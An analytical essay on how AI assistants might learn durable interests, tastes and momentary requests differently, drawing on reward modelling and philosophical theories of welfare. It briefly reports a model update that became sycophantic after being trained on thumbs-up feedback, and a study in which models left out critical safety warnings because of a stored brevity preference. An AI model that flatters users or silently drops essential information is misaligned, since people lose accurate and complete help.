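# Why durable interests, personal tastes and momentary requests need different learning regimes

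## Three layers of preference and what it means to learn them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude keep notes from earlier conversations and use what they record about a person's work, habits and plans to tailor later answers. Developers call this personalisation, and it depends on an estimate of what the person wants. But people want things in different ways. Someone can want to stay healthy for decades, prefer jazz to opera, and want a taxi right now. The claim examined here is that an assistant should learn these three kinds of preference from different evidence, at different speeds, and with a different readiness to do as the person says. Machine learning has mostly combined them into a single quantity instead.

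Suppose a language student needs a certificate to work abroad. The student likes short replies and can't stand jokes in them. One evening, the student asks the assistant for a finished essay to hand in. The student sincerely wants all of these things, and they are usually compatible. But this request conflicts with the goal of earning the certificate, because an essay written by the assistant gives the student no practice in the language.

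The certificate is a *durable interest*, something that affects how well a person's life goes over months or years, whether or not they are thinking of it now. Health and close relationships are others. Liking short replies is a *taste*, a recurring liking for one option or manner over another when neither is better for the person apart from the liking. The essay is a *momentary request*, what a person asks for in the present exchange. A *layer* is any of these three, treated as something an assistant can learn. In research on assistants' memory, *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) uses a term close to taste, "interaction preferences", for how a user wants to be assisted.

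The layers are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Feinberg held that a person has an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. People have some interests, such as health, whether they want them or not. Other interests, such as writing a book or raising a family, exist only because the person wants the thing, and they end if the person stops wanting it. The student's interest in the certificate is mostly of this second kind, because not much of it remains if the student drops the plan to work abroad. Feinberg thought that a deep-rooted and stable want can create such an interest, provided the person can do something to fulfil it and can reasonably hope to succeed, but that a mere "desire of the moment" cannot.

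A want can become an interest by lasting, with no clear moment when the change happens. A woman takes up running because she likes it better than the gym. Two years later, her sleep, her blood pressure and half her friendships depend on it, and an injury would take away much more than a pastime. Yan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest*, review a four-phase account of a similar change, though they use "interest" to mean being interested in a subject, not having one's welfare depend on it. First, something new catches a person's attention, and then repeated contact holds it. Next, the person begins to look for more without prompting, though a setback can still put them off. Finally, the subject becomes part of how they see themselves.

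From outside, the first phase of an interest looks much like a whim. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand their users, drew on a million records of what people engaged with online. About 1% of the preference histories were brief spikes, which might reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event, or the start of a lasting interest. The paper recommends treating a spike as temporary until later evidence reinforces it. Requests and tastes can also be hard to tell apart. You can't tell from the words "Keep it short" alone whether the user means one answer or every answer.

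### How an assistant learns

A *learning regime* is the combination of three settings that an assistant applies to a layer: the evidence it uses, its update speed and its deference. *Update speed* is how far one new observation moves its estimate of what the person wants. *Deference* is how far it acts on what the person says they want when its own estimate of what is good for them differs. The student might reasonably expect a high update speed for jokes, so that the assistant stops making them after one complaint. It would be odd for the assistant to conclude just as quickly, from one request for an essay, that the student no longer cares about the language.

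Information about people reaches an assistant's behaviour by three main routes. One is training, which adjusts the numbers inside the model. Because one model usually serves everybody, training it changes the assistant for everybody. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on narrower data, but Sampson and Bogen (2025) report in *It's (Getting) Personal* that developers mostly do this for groups of users or specialist fields and seldom for one person. Storing a person's details inside the model is also awkward because capacity is limited and changing a detail often means retraining, according to the survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026).

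An assistant therefore usually stores what it retains about an individual outside the model, in *user memory*, the information it keeps between conversations. Software saves a note, such as "preparing for a language certificate", and later gives it to the model along with a new question. The student and a stranger get answers from the same model, which is given different text for each. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) describes short files, sorted by topic, which Claude updates during a chat and the user can edit. By default Claude stores nothing there about health or religious beliefs, so some of a person's most important interests stay out of memory unless the person changes a setting. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a ChatGPT system that works in the background across many conversations and revises notes as time passes, so that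 by August a note about a trip planned for July says the user has taken it.

The remaining route is the text of the current conversation. It takes effect at once but doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless something from it is saved to memory. Information can also pass from one route to another, since OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user leaves the relevant setting on.

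The routes don't correspond neatly to the layers, with conversation for requests and memory for tastes. The student may mention the certificate once, in passing, in a chat that leaves no note, while a request for one short answer may end up in memory as a permanent trait.

### One reward function for everything

The approach that the claim opposes relies on a single scoring rule. A *reward function* gives a number to each thing an AI system might do, higher for better, and training pushes the system towards the higher numbers. Nobody can write out by hand what makes an answer good, so researchers estimate the function from people's choices. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, and the researchers fitted a reward function that predicted which clip a person would pick. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model,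 a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores. For options A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B):

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The chance that someone chooses one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Chess ratings use the same idea. Developers later applied the method to pairs of written answers, and this approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard way of training assistants.

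Suppose the student chooses between a finished essay and a guided outline on twenty occasions, taking the essay on ten weekday evenings and the outline on ten Sunday mornings. If each option has one fixed score, the best fit scores them equally and predicts a 50% chance of each on every occasion, even though knowing the day is enough to predict every choice. Pooling different people causes a similar problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a reward function shared by one user who likes formal answers and another who likes casual ones. The function averages their preferences and satisfies neither user.

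In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) place this method within a wider "preferentist" approach, which holds that AI systems should satisfy people's preferences. They argue that rewards are usually scalar, so one number has to cover everything a person values, and that researchers also tend to treat rewards as independent of context and static. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) emphasize the last point in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, saying that existing techniques model human preferences with "a single, static reward function". In August 2026, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* still made much the same criticism of how developers fine-tune language models.

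The single reward is easier to defend than its critics sometimes admit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how they would trade quality against cost and one score can represent that. They object to using it for an assistant that helps one person across many contexts over a long time. A defender can reply that a reward function could take the date, the conversation and the contents of memory as inputs, and so score the essay high on Tuesday and low on Sunday. I think this reply is correct but incomplete.

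 It moves the dispute from the number of functions to what goes into them, and how an assistant should learn each part.

In practice, training also now uses more than one signal. OpenAI describes rating a model's responses with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. In a 2025 update to GPT-4o, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check, according to the company's account in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. The model became fawning, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Critics of the single reward can cite the episode as a case of momentary approval crowding out longer-term satisfaction, but OpenAI's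 proposed remedy was a different weighting, which a single combined score can accommodate.

### Six things an assistant could align with

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, an early paper by the DeepMind philosopher Gabriel (2020), carefully distinguishes between six possible targets: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. For the student, the choice among these targets determines what happens that evening. Yet researchers often use such words interchangeably, as *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) found in a review of more than 400 papers.

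An assistant that follows *instructions* writes an essay. Gabriel uses King Midas to warn against taking requests too literally. Here, the student may get two thousand flawless words that no learner could have produced, and the teacher may question them. An assistant that follows *expressed intentions* works out what the student meant and writes on the set topic at the student's own level. That essay is more useful tonight, but it does no more to help the student earn the certificate. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. If the broader goal is to learn the language, the assistant has a reason not to write the essay at all.

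*Revealed preferences* are those an observer infers from what someone does rather than says. If the student has asked for finished homework most evenings this month, the assistant supplies more of it, perhaps before being asked. Gabriel objects that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour (the student may be exhausted, afraid of failing, or bored with the course) and that people often prefer things that harm them. *Informed preferences* are what the student would want if rational and well informed, for instance about how little an essay written by someone else helps in an exam. The student would then probably want an outline and some corrections. But as Gabriel notes, following Hume, full information is compatible with any goal, so a well-informed student can still prefer the evening off. The assistant also has to use its own judgement to correct the preferences it observes.

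If the target is the student's *interests*, meaning what is objectively best for the student, the assistant offers practice and may decline to write the essay. Gabriel's main objection is a moral one, that people aren't entitled to something just because it is in their interest. If a ghostwritten essay would help the student get the certificate, an assistant devoted to the student's interests would write it and give the school's objection no weight. If the target is *values*, the assistant does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that, so honesty towards the school matters. Gabriel favours this option because moral principles can combine a person's own direction with objective limits. This option leaves open whose principles to use. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) still finds simpler formulas inadequate, calling both alignment with intentions and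 "helpful, honest and harmless" incomplete.

Gabriel treats the six as candidates for guiding all of an assistant's conduct, but in the student's case several seem better suited to parts of it. Instructions and intentions fit the momentary request, and interests fit the certificate. None of the six is specifically about taste, but revealed preferences suit it well, since a liking for short replies shows in behaviour and seldom does harm. Only values involve other people. The three layers concern what one person wants or needs, so the school's objection to cheating is a separate reason for refusing the essay, and it would apply even if the essay did the student no harm.

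### Three separate theses

The case for separate regimes is really three theses, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

According to the *evidence thesis*, an observation that is informative about one layer can be nearly worthless for another. The student's typed words are excellent evidence of the request, but repeated choices are better evidence of taste, and practice results are useful evidence of progress towards the certificate. Current memory systems tend to ignore such differences. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) uses the term "preference flattening" for the practice of storing long-held habits and one-off mentions as equally valid. *HabitusMem* (2026) addresses this by storing each belief about the user with its evidence, scope and current status. It beat other memory systems on two benchmarks, but in its own analyses the gains come from other parts of the training,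 so the result is weaker support for the thesis than it first appears.

The *speed thesis* is that no single update speed suits every layer. *DynamicMem* (2026), a benchmark of memory over long periods, found that the mechanism that helps a system retain a stable fact often prevents it from adopting a changed one, and no design it tested did best at both. This is a real drawback of using one speed, but it doesn't show that the speeds should be divided by interests, tastes and requests. Dividing them by subject matter might work as well.

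The *deference thesis* says that an assistant should give a person's stated wishes different weight depending on the layer, following them readily on matters of taste and more cautiously when a durable interest is at stake. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, the companies' published rules for their models, mostly concern this thesis. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, shows what can happen when an assistant applies a taste too broadly. He tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. With neutral memory, 4–16% of answers left out a critical item, depending on the model. Adding one saved line, "prefers short, simple answers", raised the range to 12–64%, and most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Brevity didn't force these omissions, since one model, asked where to put a generator, kept the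 essential warning about distance in a 23-word answer. Likewise, an assistant that knows the student likes short replies should state an examination deadline in one line rather than leave it out.

Someone who believes adults should get what they ask for can accept the first two theses and reject the third. Their assistant would track the student's progress through practice results, keep its estimate of the student's goal unchanged after one bad evening, perhaps mention the certificate once, and then write the essay.

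## Deciding which layer has authority: theories of welfare and desire

An assistant that writes a student's essay and one that offers practice instead can both count as helpful, depending on what helping someone means. Philosophers treat this as a question about *welfare*, or well-being, which means what is good for a person in itself and not just as a means to something else. Here, a layer has authority when it determines what benefits the person. The other layers may still be evidence of that benefit or ways of getting it.

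Even if a theory of welfare establishes what is good for a student, it doesn't settle on its own what an assistant should do. In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) imagines having good reason to become an artist or a labour organiser although one's own life will go worse as a result. Friends and family may still have reason to help with that choice. Scanlon also points out that people seldom think about their own well-being as such. They listen to music because they enjoy it, and it would be odd to add that enjoyment makes for a better life. The idea of well-being matters more to someone who wants to benefit another person, as a parent or a friend does, and an assistant is in roughly that position.

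*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorts theories of welfare into three kinds, a classification philosophers still use. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one, while desire theorists hold that it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

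### Hedonism

Parfit describes a hedonist argument about someone who has knowledge and an active mind but neither enjoys these things nor wants them to continue. Hedonists claim that these things are then not good for the person, and conclude that all their value came from the enjoyment. Parfit replies that this assumes the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge and enjoyment might each have little value alone but a great deal together.

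He also doubts that all pleasures have a feeling in common. Quenching a fierce thirst doesn't feel like reading a tragedy. In both cases, though, the person wants the experience while having it, and a *preference hedonist* measures pleasure by that desire. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A preference hedonist can accept that thinking in torment was the better state of mind for Freud.

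On this theory, none of the three layers has authority in itself, because each is evidence about experience. Tastes come closest, because to like jazz is to like an experience. A request is more like a forecast, since the student who asks for the essay expects a better evening with the work done, and may be wrong. The certificate matters for the months or years of experience it leads to, so a hedonist could give it great weight even on a night when the student gives it none.

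The standard objection to hedonism is about deception. Scanlon describes someone who is happy only because they mistake artful deceivers for devoted friends. They never find out, but it still seems that a life with true friends would have been better for them. Similarly, suppose an assistant praises every weak essay a student writes. The student enjoys a year of imagined progress and, for unrelated reasons, never sits the exam. A hedonist can object only to the risk of discovery or to pleasures missed elsewhere, but most people would also want to object to the false praise.

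### Getting what one wants

Desire theorists can explain what went wrong by pointing out that the student wanted to make progress and didn't. They can also allow that different things are good for different people, since people want different things. Their strongest argument comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, quoted in Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019). Railton argues that whatever is good for a person must be something that person would find attractive to some degree, and that any other view would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call this requirement the resonance constraint.

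The simplest desire theory counts too many desires because it counts all of them. In Parfit's example, you meet a stranger with a disease that doctors believe to be fatal, and you strongly want the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but you never meet again and never find out. It is hard to believe that this makes your life go better. Parfit therefore considers a Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. This distinction can be subtle. On this theory, an exile who simply wants their children to flourish is no worse off if an avalanche kills one of them far away. But if the children fail because of mistakes the exile made in raising them, the exile has failed at being a good parent, which is bad for the exile even if they never find out.

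A desire theory's implications for the three layers depend on how it weighs desires against each other. Heathwood writes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all desire theorists agree that fulfilling a stronger desire does more good, but they agree less about whether it matters how long someone has had the desire. If only strength matters, a strong wish that lasts five minutes can outrank a mild ambition that has lasted ten years, and momentary requests have as good a claim to authority as the other two layers.

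The familiar objection to the desire theory is that people want things that are bad for them. In *The problem of defective desires*, Heathwood (2005) considers the kinds of desire critics have in mind, including ill-informed, irrational and artificially aroused ones, and argues that none refutes the theory. A desire theorist can say that the best outcome is the one with the greatest balance of fulfilled over frustrated desires across a life. Getting the essay fulfils one desire tonight but may frustrate many later ones, so it can be bad for the student even though the student wants it. This defence relies on adding up desires, which Parfit's best-known example challenges.

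### The addiction example

Parfit asks you to imagine that he injects you with an addictive drug. From then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour. He gives you ample supplies, so this never happens. The injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now. You would prefer not to become an addict, and you will always regret having become one, but only mildly, since the addiction causes you little trouble beyond having to carry the drug around.

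Parfit calls a theory *summative* if it adds up all of a person's desires, counting fulfilled ones as positive and unfulfilled ones as negative, each according to its strength:

total = (sum of the strengths of fulfilled desires) − (sum of the strengths of unfulfilled desires)

Suppose each morning's craving has a strength of 8 and your wish to be free of the drug counts for 2 a day. A year as an addict gives you 8 − 2 = 6 points a day, or 2,190 in total. A year without the drug fulfils only your wish to be free of it, which gives you 2 points a day, or 730. The summative theory therefore implies that Parfit has made you much better off by addicting you. He finds this implausible, and someone who isn't a hedonist can agree.

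Ignoring every desire that a person would prefer not to have would not repair the theory, because if someone were in agony, we would have to ignore their wish for the pain to stop. They intensely want not to be in that state, but they would also prefer not to have this desire, because without it the state wouldn't be painful.

Parfit prefers to count only *global* desires, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. If your global desire is not to be an addict, the theory leaves out your cravings. Parfit argues that you already took them into account when you formed the global desire. In his second case, someone can choose between fifty superb years and an indefinitely long life of days barely worth living, each with a few small pleasures. A long enough series of small fulfilments must eventually add up to more than the fifty years, yet most people would choose the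 fifty years.

A global desire looks much like a durable interest that the person endorses, and the addict's morning cravings look like requests. The cravings are sincere, strong and very regular. An assistant that tallied the addict's requests would record 365 a year for the drug and perhaps one remark against it. On the global theory, that one remark has authority, so the amount of evidence for a desire is a poor guide to how much authority it has.

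Gabriel observes that reinforcement learning maximises total reward over time, and so probably fits more easily with moral theories that also maximise a total, such as utilitarianism. If developers reward an assistant with a point for each request it fulfils, the system has the structure of the summative theory and faces the same objection.

The global theory also has a problem with self-sacrifice. Heathwood describes a person who diverts a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto themselves. On reflection, the person most prefers this outcome for their life as a whole. If global preferences determine what is good for someone, the act was in the person's own interest, which it plainly wasn't. Adding up desires gives the right answer here, because the person fulfils no more desires after dying, but it gives the wrong answer about the addict.

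### Wanting, being drawn, and wanting to want

Heathwood tries to escape both problems by distinguishing two senses of desire. In the *behavioural* sense, you want whatever you are disposed to try to get. In the *genuine-attraction* sense, you want something only if it appeals to you. He borrows a case from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who is longing to walk in the country when a note comes from a depressed acquaintance. Gosling visits the acquaintance, but with a sinking heart. He chose the visit, so he wanted it most in the behavioural sense, but he didn't want it at all in the genuine-attraction sense. Heathwood proposes that only genuine-attraction desires count towards welfare.

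The person who diverts the trolley acts on a desire of the first kind. So does an addict who takes the morning injection without finding it appealing, and fulfilling that craving does not benefit them. If the injection does appeal, Heathwood accepts that the addict gains by it, but he points out that Parfit's case is very unlike real addiction, since nobody in it falls ill, loses a job or runs short of the drug. He compares the case to introducing a friend to a new food or hobby. A reader who thinks the addict's lasting regret should still count for more will prefer something like the global theory.

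Heathwood also describes a case similar to language practice. A smoker quits and spends a month fighting cravings almost without a break. In the behavioural sense of "want", he gets what he most wants all month, but he would call the month dreadful, and Heathwood agrees with him. The benefit comes later, and Heathwood even accepts that if the man died of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month, he would have been better off smoking. The student's grammar drills may be similar. They don't appeal to the student, but they are good for the student because of the appealing life abroad that comes later.

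On this view, tastes have the clearest authority because they are little more than attractions. Durable interests count because of the attractions they will eventually satisfy. The authority of requests is doubtful, because asking for something is behaviour. A student who asks for an essay may be attracted to going to bed, which a deadline extension would allow just as well. The theory is inconvenient for designers, who can record choices far more easily than attraction. Heathwood grants that attraction is harder to measure, but says that being easy to measure is no sign that a theory of welfare is true.

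Harry Frankfurt divided desires differently in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their desires, and some of these are *second-order volitions*, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. When the addict takes the drug anyway, they act on a will they don't want to have. Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a *wanton*, and Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that such a creature acts on its desires without caring which of them moves it.

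A student who says "I wish I'd stop asking you to do this for me" is expressing a second-order volition. This is very useful to an assistant because it shows which requests the student disowns. But Frankfurt was explaining what it is to be a person with a free will, and his account doesn't translate directly into a theory of welfare. Parfit's point about pain is one obstacle. Gary Watson raised another in *Free Agency* (1975): second-order desires are still only desires, so it is unclear why they should have any special authority. The student's wish to be diligent could be a passing mood, or a parent's wish that the student has absorbed. Second-order volitions also don't always favour durable interests, since an addict may be content to be moved by the craving.

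### What a better-informed person would want

Another way to deal with bad desires is to correct the mistakes behind them and then defer to what the person would want. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton instead asked what the informed self would want the actual, uninformed self to want, because an informed version of the student might already speak the language fluently and have no use for a dictionary. James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), counted only desires that come from appreciating the nature of their objects. He preferred this to an objective list because he thought a list prescribed the same goods for everyone.

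These theories usually move authority from the request towards the durable interest, while leaving it with the person. They hardly affect tastes, because learning more about short answers, for example, wouldn't make a person who likes them stop, unless the answers leave out something the person needs.

The most damaging objection to informed-desire theories uses the example of learning a language. If Scanlon fully appreciated how speaking French would change his life, he would strongly want to learn it, and learning it would then probably be good for him. But it would be good because of the enjoyment and other benefits of speaking French. The desire he would have if he thought about those benefits properly adds nothing. It is a sign of the good, and informed-desire theorists mistake it for the source. An assistant that tries to simulate what an ideally informed student would want is therefore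 taking a roundabout way to find out what the language would do for the student, and it might as well look into that directly.

The ideal may also not make sense. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could appreciate every life open to them from a single point of view, because knowing some lives from the inside requires being ignorant of others.

Scanlon suggests replacing desires with *rational aims*, which are aims a person actually has and has no good reason to give up. Because nobody can pursue everything worthwhile, it matters which aims a person has adopted. Drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, he adds that aims form a hierarchy. Someone who wants to be a physicist has reason to take certain courses, and therefore to go to the laboratory today, and therefore to find the right instrument. Most small successes contribute to a life by serving a larger goal, but some serve none. For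 example, Scanlon might aim to show his child an unusual bird on a seaside holiday, but it would be silly to say that succeeding raises his well-being by one unit.

This gives the clearest ordering of the layers so far. Tonight's essay matters to the student because it is part of a course that leads to a certificate and then a job. The request gets its importance from those later goals, and a ghostwritten essay undermines them while appearing to serve them. So the durable interest outranks the request because of an aim the student chose. Scanlon thinks welfare includes more than success in one's aims. Pleasure counts whether or not anyone aims at it, and friendship is good in ways that go beyond succeeding at having friends. He doubts that any general theory will determine how much weight each element should get.

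### Goods that do not depend on wanting

Parfit borrows the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics but still prefers the grass, so informing him would not change his preference. If you think his life would have gone better for him as a mathematician, you think that how well it goes depends on something besides his preferences. That is the best argument for an objective list of what makes a life go well or badly. Parfit suggests that the good things might include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. The bad things include deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) concludes that, although subjective theories are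 intuitively appealing, "we should be ready to abandon" them for an objective one.

On an objective list theory, a durable interest can have authority over someone who has no desire for it, and this is also the strongest objection to the theory. Heathwood (2014) can't see how any supposed objective good, such as freedom, could in itself benefit a person who doesn't like it, want it or care about it. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, defends desires as odd as wanting to count blades of grass. He argues that fulfilling such a desire contributes to well-being, provided the person can describe its object in a way that lets others see the attraction. Eden Lin has replied that being attracted should be enough. Lin seems to be right about tastes, since people shouldn't have to explain the appeal of jazz before they can hear it.

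Parfit ends with a compromise that he doesn't quite endorse. Perhaps what is good for someone is to have the things on the list *and* to want them strongly, with either alone worth little or nothing. An assistant that pushed a good on an unwilling person would then achieve very little, even by the objective theorist's standard, unless the person came to care about it.

Ronald Dworkin's distinction in *Life's Dominion* (1993) comes closest to the layers, though it doesn't follow the divisions between these theories. People have *experiential interests* in things they do because they like the experience, such as playing softball or eating well. They have *critical interests* in things that make their lives better, and they can be wrong about what those are. Dworkin thought a close relationship with his children mattered to him in this second way. He believed that his life would be worse if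 he didn't want that relationship, and he didn't value it just because he happened to want the experience. People who enjoy softball needn't think their lives would be worse if they didn't want to play it.

Tastes are roughly experiential interests, and the certificate is probably a critical one. However, a durable interest need not be critical. Avoiding years of toothache is entirely experiential, but it counts as a durable interest here because it affects how life goes for a long time. Dworkin also argued elsewhere that something can't make a person's life better if that person has a settled conviction that it has no value. This limit brings his view closer to Parfit's compromise than to a plain objective list. His use of the distinction in cases of dementia concerns conflicts between earlier and present preferences.

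### The strength of a wish and the claim to help

How much a benefit obliges others is a separate question from what benefits a person. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) gives the example of a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. He cares about the monument at least as much as about eating, but that doesn't mean strangers have as much reason to help him build it as to help him get enough food, even if both would require the same sacrifice from them. He may have some claim to help with the monument, but the strength of that claim depends on what the interest is, and the importance he attaches to it doesn't determine that strength. Scanlon called this property of an interest its *urgency*.

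People do seem to judge claims by an objective standard of this kind, but Scanlon admitted that he found the reasons for doing so "inconclusive and possibly circular". The policy writer Matt Bruenig raised another objection in an argument about welfare payments. Scanlon's example is about aid, but Bruenig considers a cash transfer income rather than aid. In his view, it belongs to the recipient as a wage does, and nobody has the right to rank what people spend their wages on.

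Someone who pays for an assistant could raise the same objection, saying that its work is theirs to direct and that urgency is for strangers deciding whom to rescue. This is partly right, since Scanlon was asking what people owe to strangers, and answering one user's question seldom takes anything from another's. But his point still applies when one person's own layers compete for the same answer, because a reply has limited length and the user has limited attention. Within one reply, a strong liking for brevity competes with a mild interest in not being poisoned by a generator, and it would be strange to choose between them by asking which the user feels more strongly about.

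This separates the content of a taste from its weight. Only the person's liking determines what would satisfy a taste. If the student prefers short answers, then short answers are better for the student, and no expert could show otherwise. But the intensity of a taste doesn't determine how much weight it should have against something else. Someone who is passionate about brevity has no stronger case for leaving out the warning than someone who mildly prefers it. Cahyono's experiment with brevity shows the effect of getting the content of a taste right and its weight wrong.

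### Whether preferences are the wrong target

The philosophers above mostly argue about which desires matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion than any of them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI system, at least if it is a general assistant, should not have a person's preferences as its target.

It begins with a problem about inference. Researchers who estimate preferences from behaviour commonly use a more general form of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing an option c depends on its expected utility, E[U(c)], which is its value to the chooser averaged over the ways things might turn out:

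P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The number β measures how reliably a person picks what they prefer. At zero their choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves their product unchanged, so the predicted choices are the same. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether a student who asks for finished essays every evening wants essays and is good at getting what they want, or wants to learn and reliably chooses against that preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem.

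They then question whether people always have a preference to infer. A person may have no settled ranking of a career abroad against evenings with a sick parent, because the two are valuable in ways that don't convert into each other. A utility function must still assign a number to each. People construct many preferences from reasons and values when they face a choice, so a system that records only the choice loses the reasons. Scanlon made a similar point about French. And the standard theory of rational choice, on which people should maximise expected utility, doesn't cover which preferences are acceptable to begin with.

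Because preferences vary with time and context, "match the person's preferences" doesn't pick out a single target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning AI with the normative ideal of a good assistant, and more generally with standards suited to each system's social role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate. They present this as a research agenda and say they don't have a decisive argument for any one thesis.

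On this proposal, authority belongs to the standards of the role rather than to any of the three layers. Those standards determine when a request is enough and when an interest should count against it. Scanlon similarly suggested that whether other people should promote your well-being or help with your aims may depend on whether they are your friend, your lover or your parent. But roles are easy to invoke and hard to specify. A good secretary types the letter as dictated, while a good tutor doesn't write the student's essay. A general-purpose assistant does both jobs, so we can't tell from the phrase "a good assistant" which role applies when a student asks for an essay.

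Defenders of preferences also have a reply, which draws partly on Scanlon's lecture. Discussing social choice, he allows that a society can treat its members' preferences as sovereign, and regard second-guessing them as paternalistic, without supposing that preferences are what makes anything good. Similarly, an assistant might be right to act on the student's preferences because the life is the student's, even if those preferences aren't what makes that life go well. The argument from inference is not an objection to this position, since a student who types a request has stated a preference and nobody has to infer it. The argument from conflict is still an objection, because the same student has stated two preferences that conflict.

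### Where the theories meet and part

The table sets the main theories against the layers. Its last column concerns an interest that the person rejects while knowing the facts.

| Theory | Durable interests | Tastes | Momentary requests | An interest the person knowingly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Count for the experiences they lead to | Good guide to what will be pleasant | A forecast of pleasure, possibly wrong | Counts if life would be happier with it |
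| Actual desires, added up | Count as present wants and for later wants they help fulfil | Count by strength | Count by strength, on the same scale as interests | Counts only through other wants |
| Global desires | Have authority if the person wants them for their life | Matter through wishes about how life should go | Little authority of their own | No authority |
| Genuine attraction | Count for the attractions they will satisfy | Clearest authority | Count only if the thing appeals | Counts only through other attractions |
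| Informed desires | Have authority if the informed person would want them | Hardly change with information | Have authority if they survive the facts | No authority |
| Rational aims, with pleasure | Have authority if they are worthwhile aims of the person | Matter through enjoyment | Take their importance from the goals they serve | Counts mainly through pleasure or other aims |
| Objective list | Have authority regardless of wanting | Matter if enjoyment is on the list | Matter if liberty is on the list | Keeps its authority |

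The theories agree most in the tastes column, though they differ on how much tastes matter. Whether one evening's music was jazz or opera hardly matters on a global-desire theory but matters a good deal on an attraction theory. Still, no theory on the list supplies a reason to give jazz lovers opera. A taste has authority here because nothing opposes it, and it loses that authority when something does, as when someone likes short answers but a shorter answer would be less safe.

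When a person's own wants conflict, the theories disagree about requests more than the requests column suggests. If the student still hopes to work abroad, most of the theories favour practice over the finished essay, though for different reasons, so a designer can often decide what to do without choosing between them. The exception is the theory that adds up actual desires, because its answer depends on how badly the student wants to go to bed.

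The theories disagree most deeply over the last column. Take a man with high blood pressure who has read the figures, loves salty food and doesn't want to hear about it again. An objective-list theorist who lists health says that his health matters regardless. A hedonist counts the misery of a possible stroke, and someone who adds up desires counts everything the stroke would stop him from doing. An informed-desire theorist may have to side with him, since he already knows the risks. Scanlon is unsure whether health matters apart from its effects. If a woman with a diseased organ died in an accident before the disease affected her experience or her aims, he doesn't think it clear that the disease made her life any worse.

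Such pure cases are rare, because a stroke interferes with almost anything a person might want, including enjoying dinner. Most of the theories can therefore treat the man's health as a durable interest even though he says he doesn't care about it. If the student loses all wish to work abroad, however, only the objective-list theorist can still make much of a case for the certificate and its grammar drills. Even that case is for knowledge and skill in general, which the student could get by learning something else.

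## Estimating how long each layer lasts

Most theories of welfare give a language certificate much less weight once the student stops wanting to work abroad, so it matters how often people drop such aims. The definition of a durable interest concerns what is at stake for someone, not how long they go on caring about it. Interests may therefore not outlast tastes, or tastes outlast requests, even though the names of the layers make that order sound true by definition. Researchers can test it by measuring how long people go on caring about each.

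### Drift and noise

Psychologists usually study stability by asking the same people the same questions twice and computing a *retest correlation*, which measures how well the earlier scores predict the later ones. It is 1 if the prediction is perfect and 0 if the earlier scores are no help. Because the correlation compares people with each other, it misses any change they share. If everyone in a group came to care more about security by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1.

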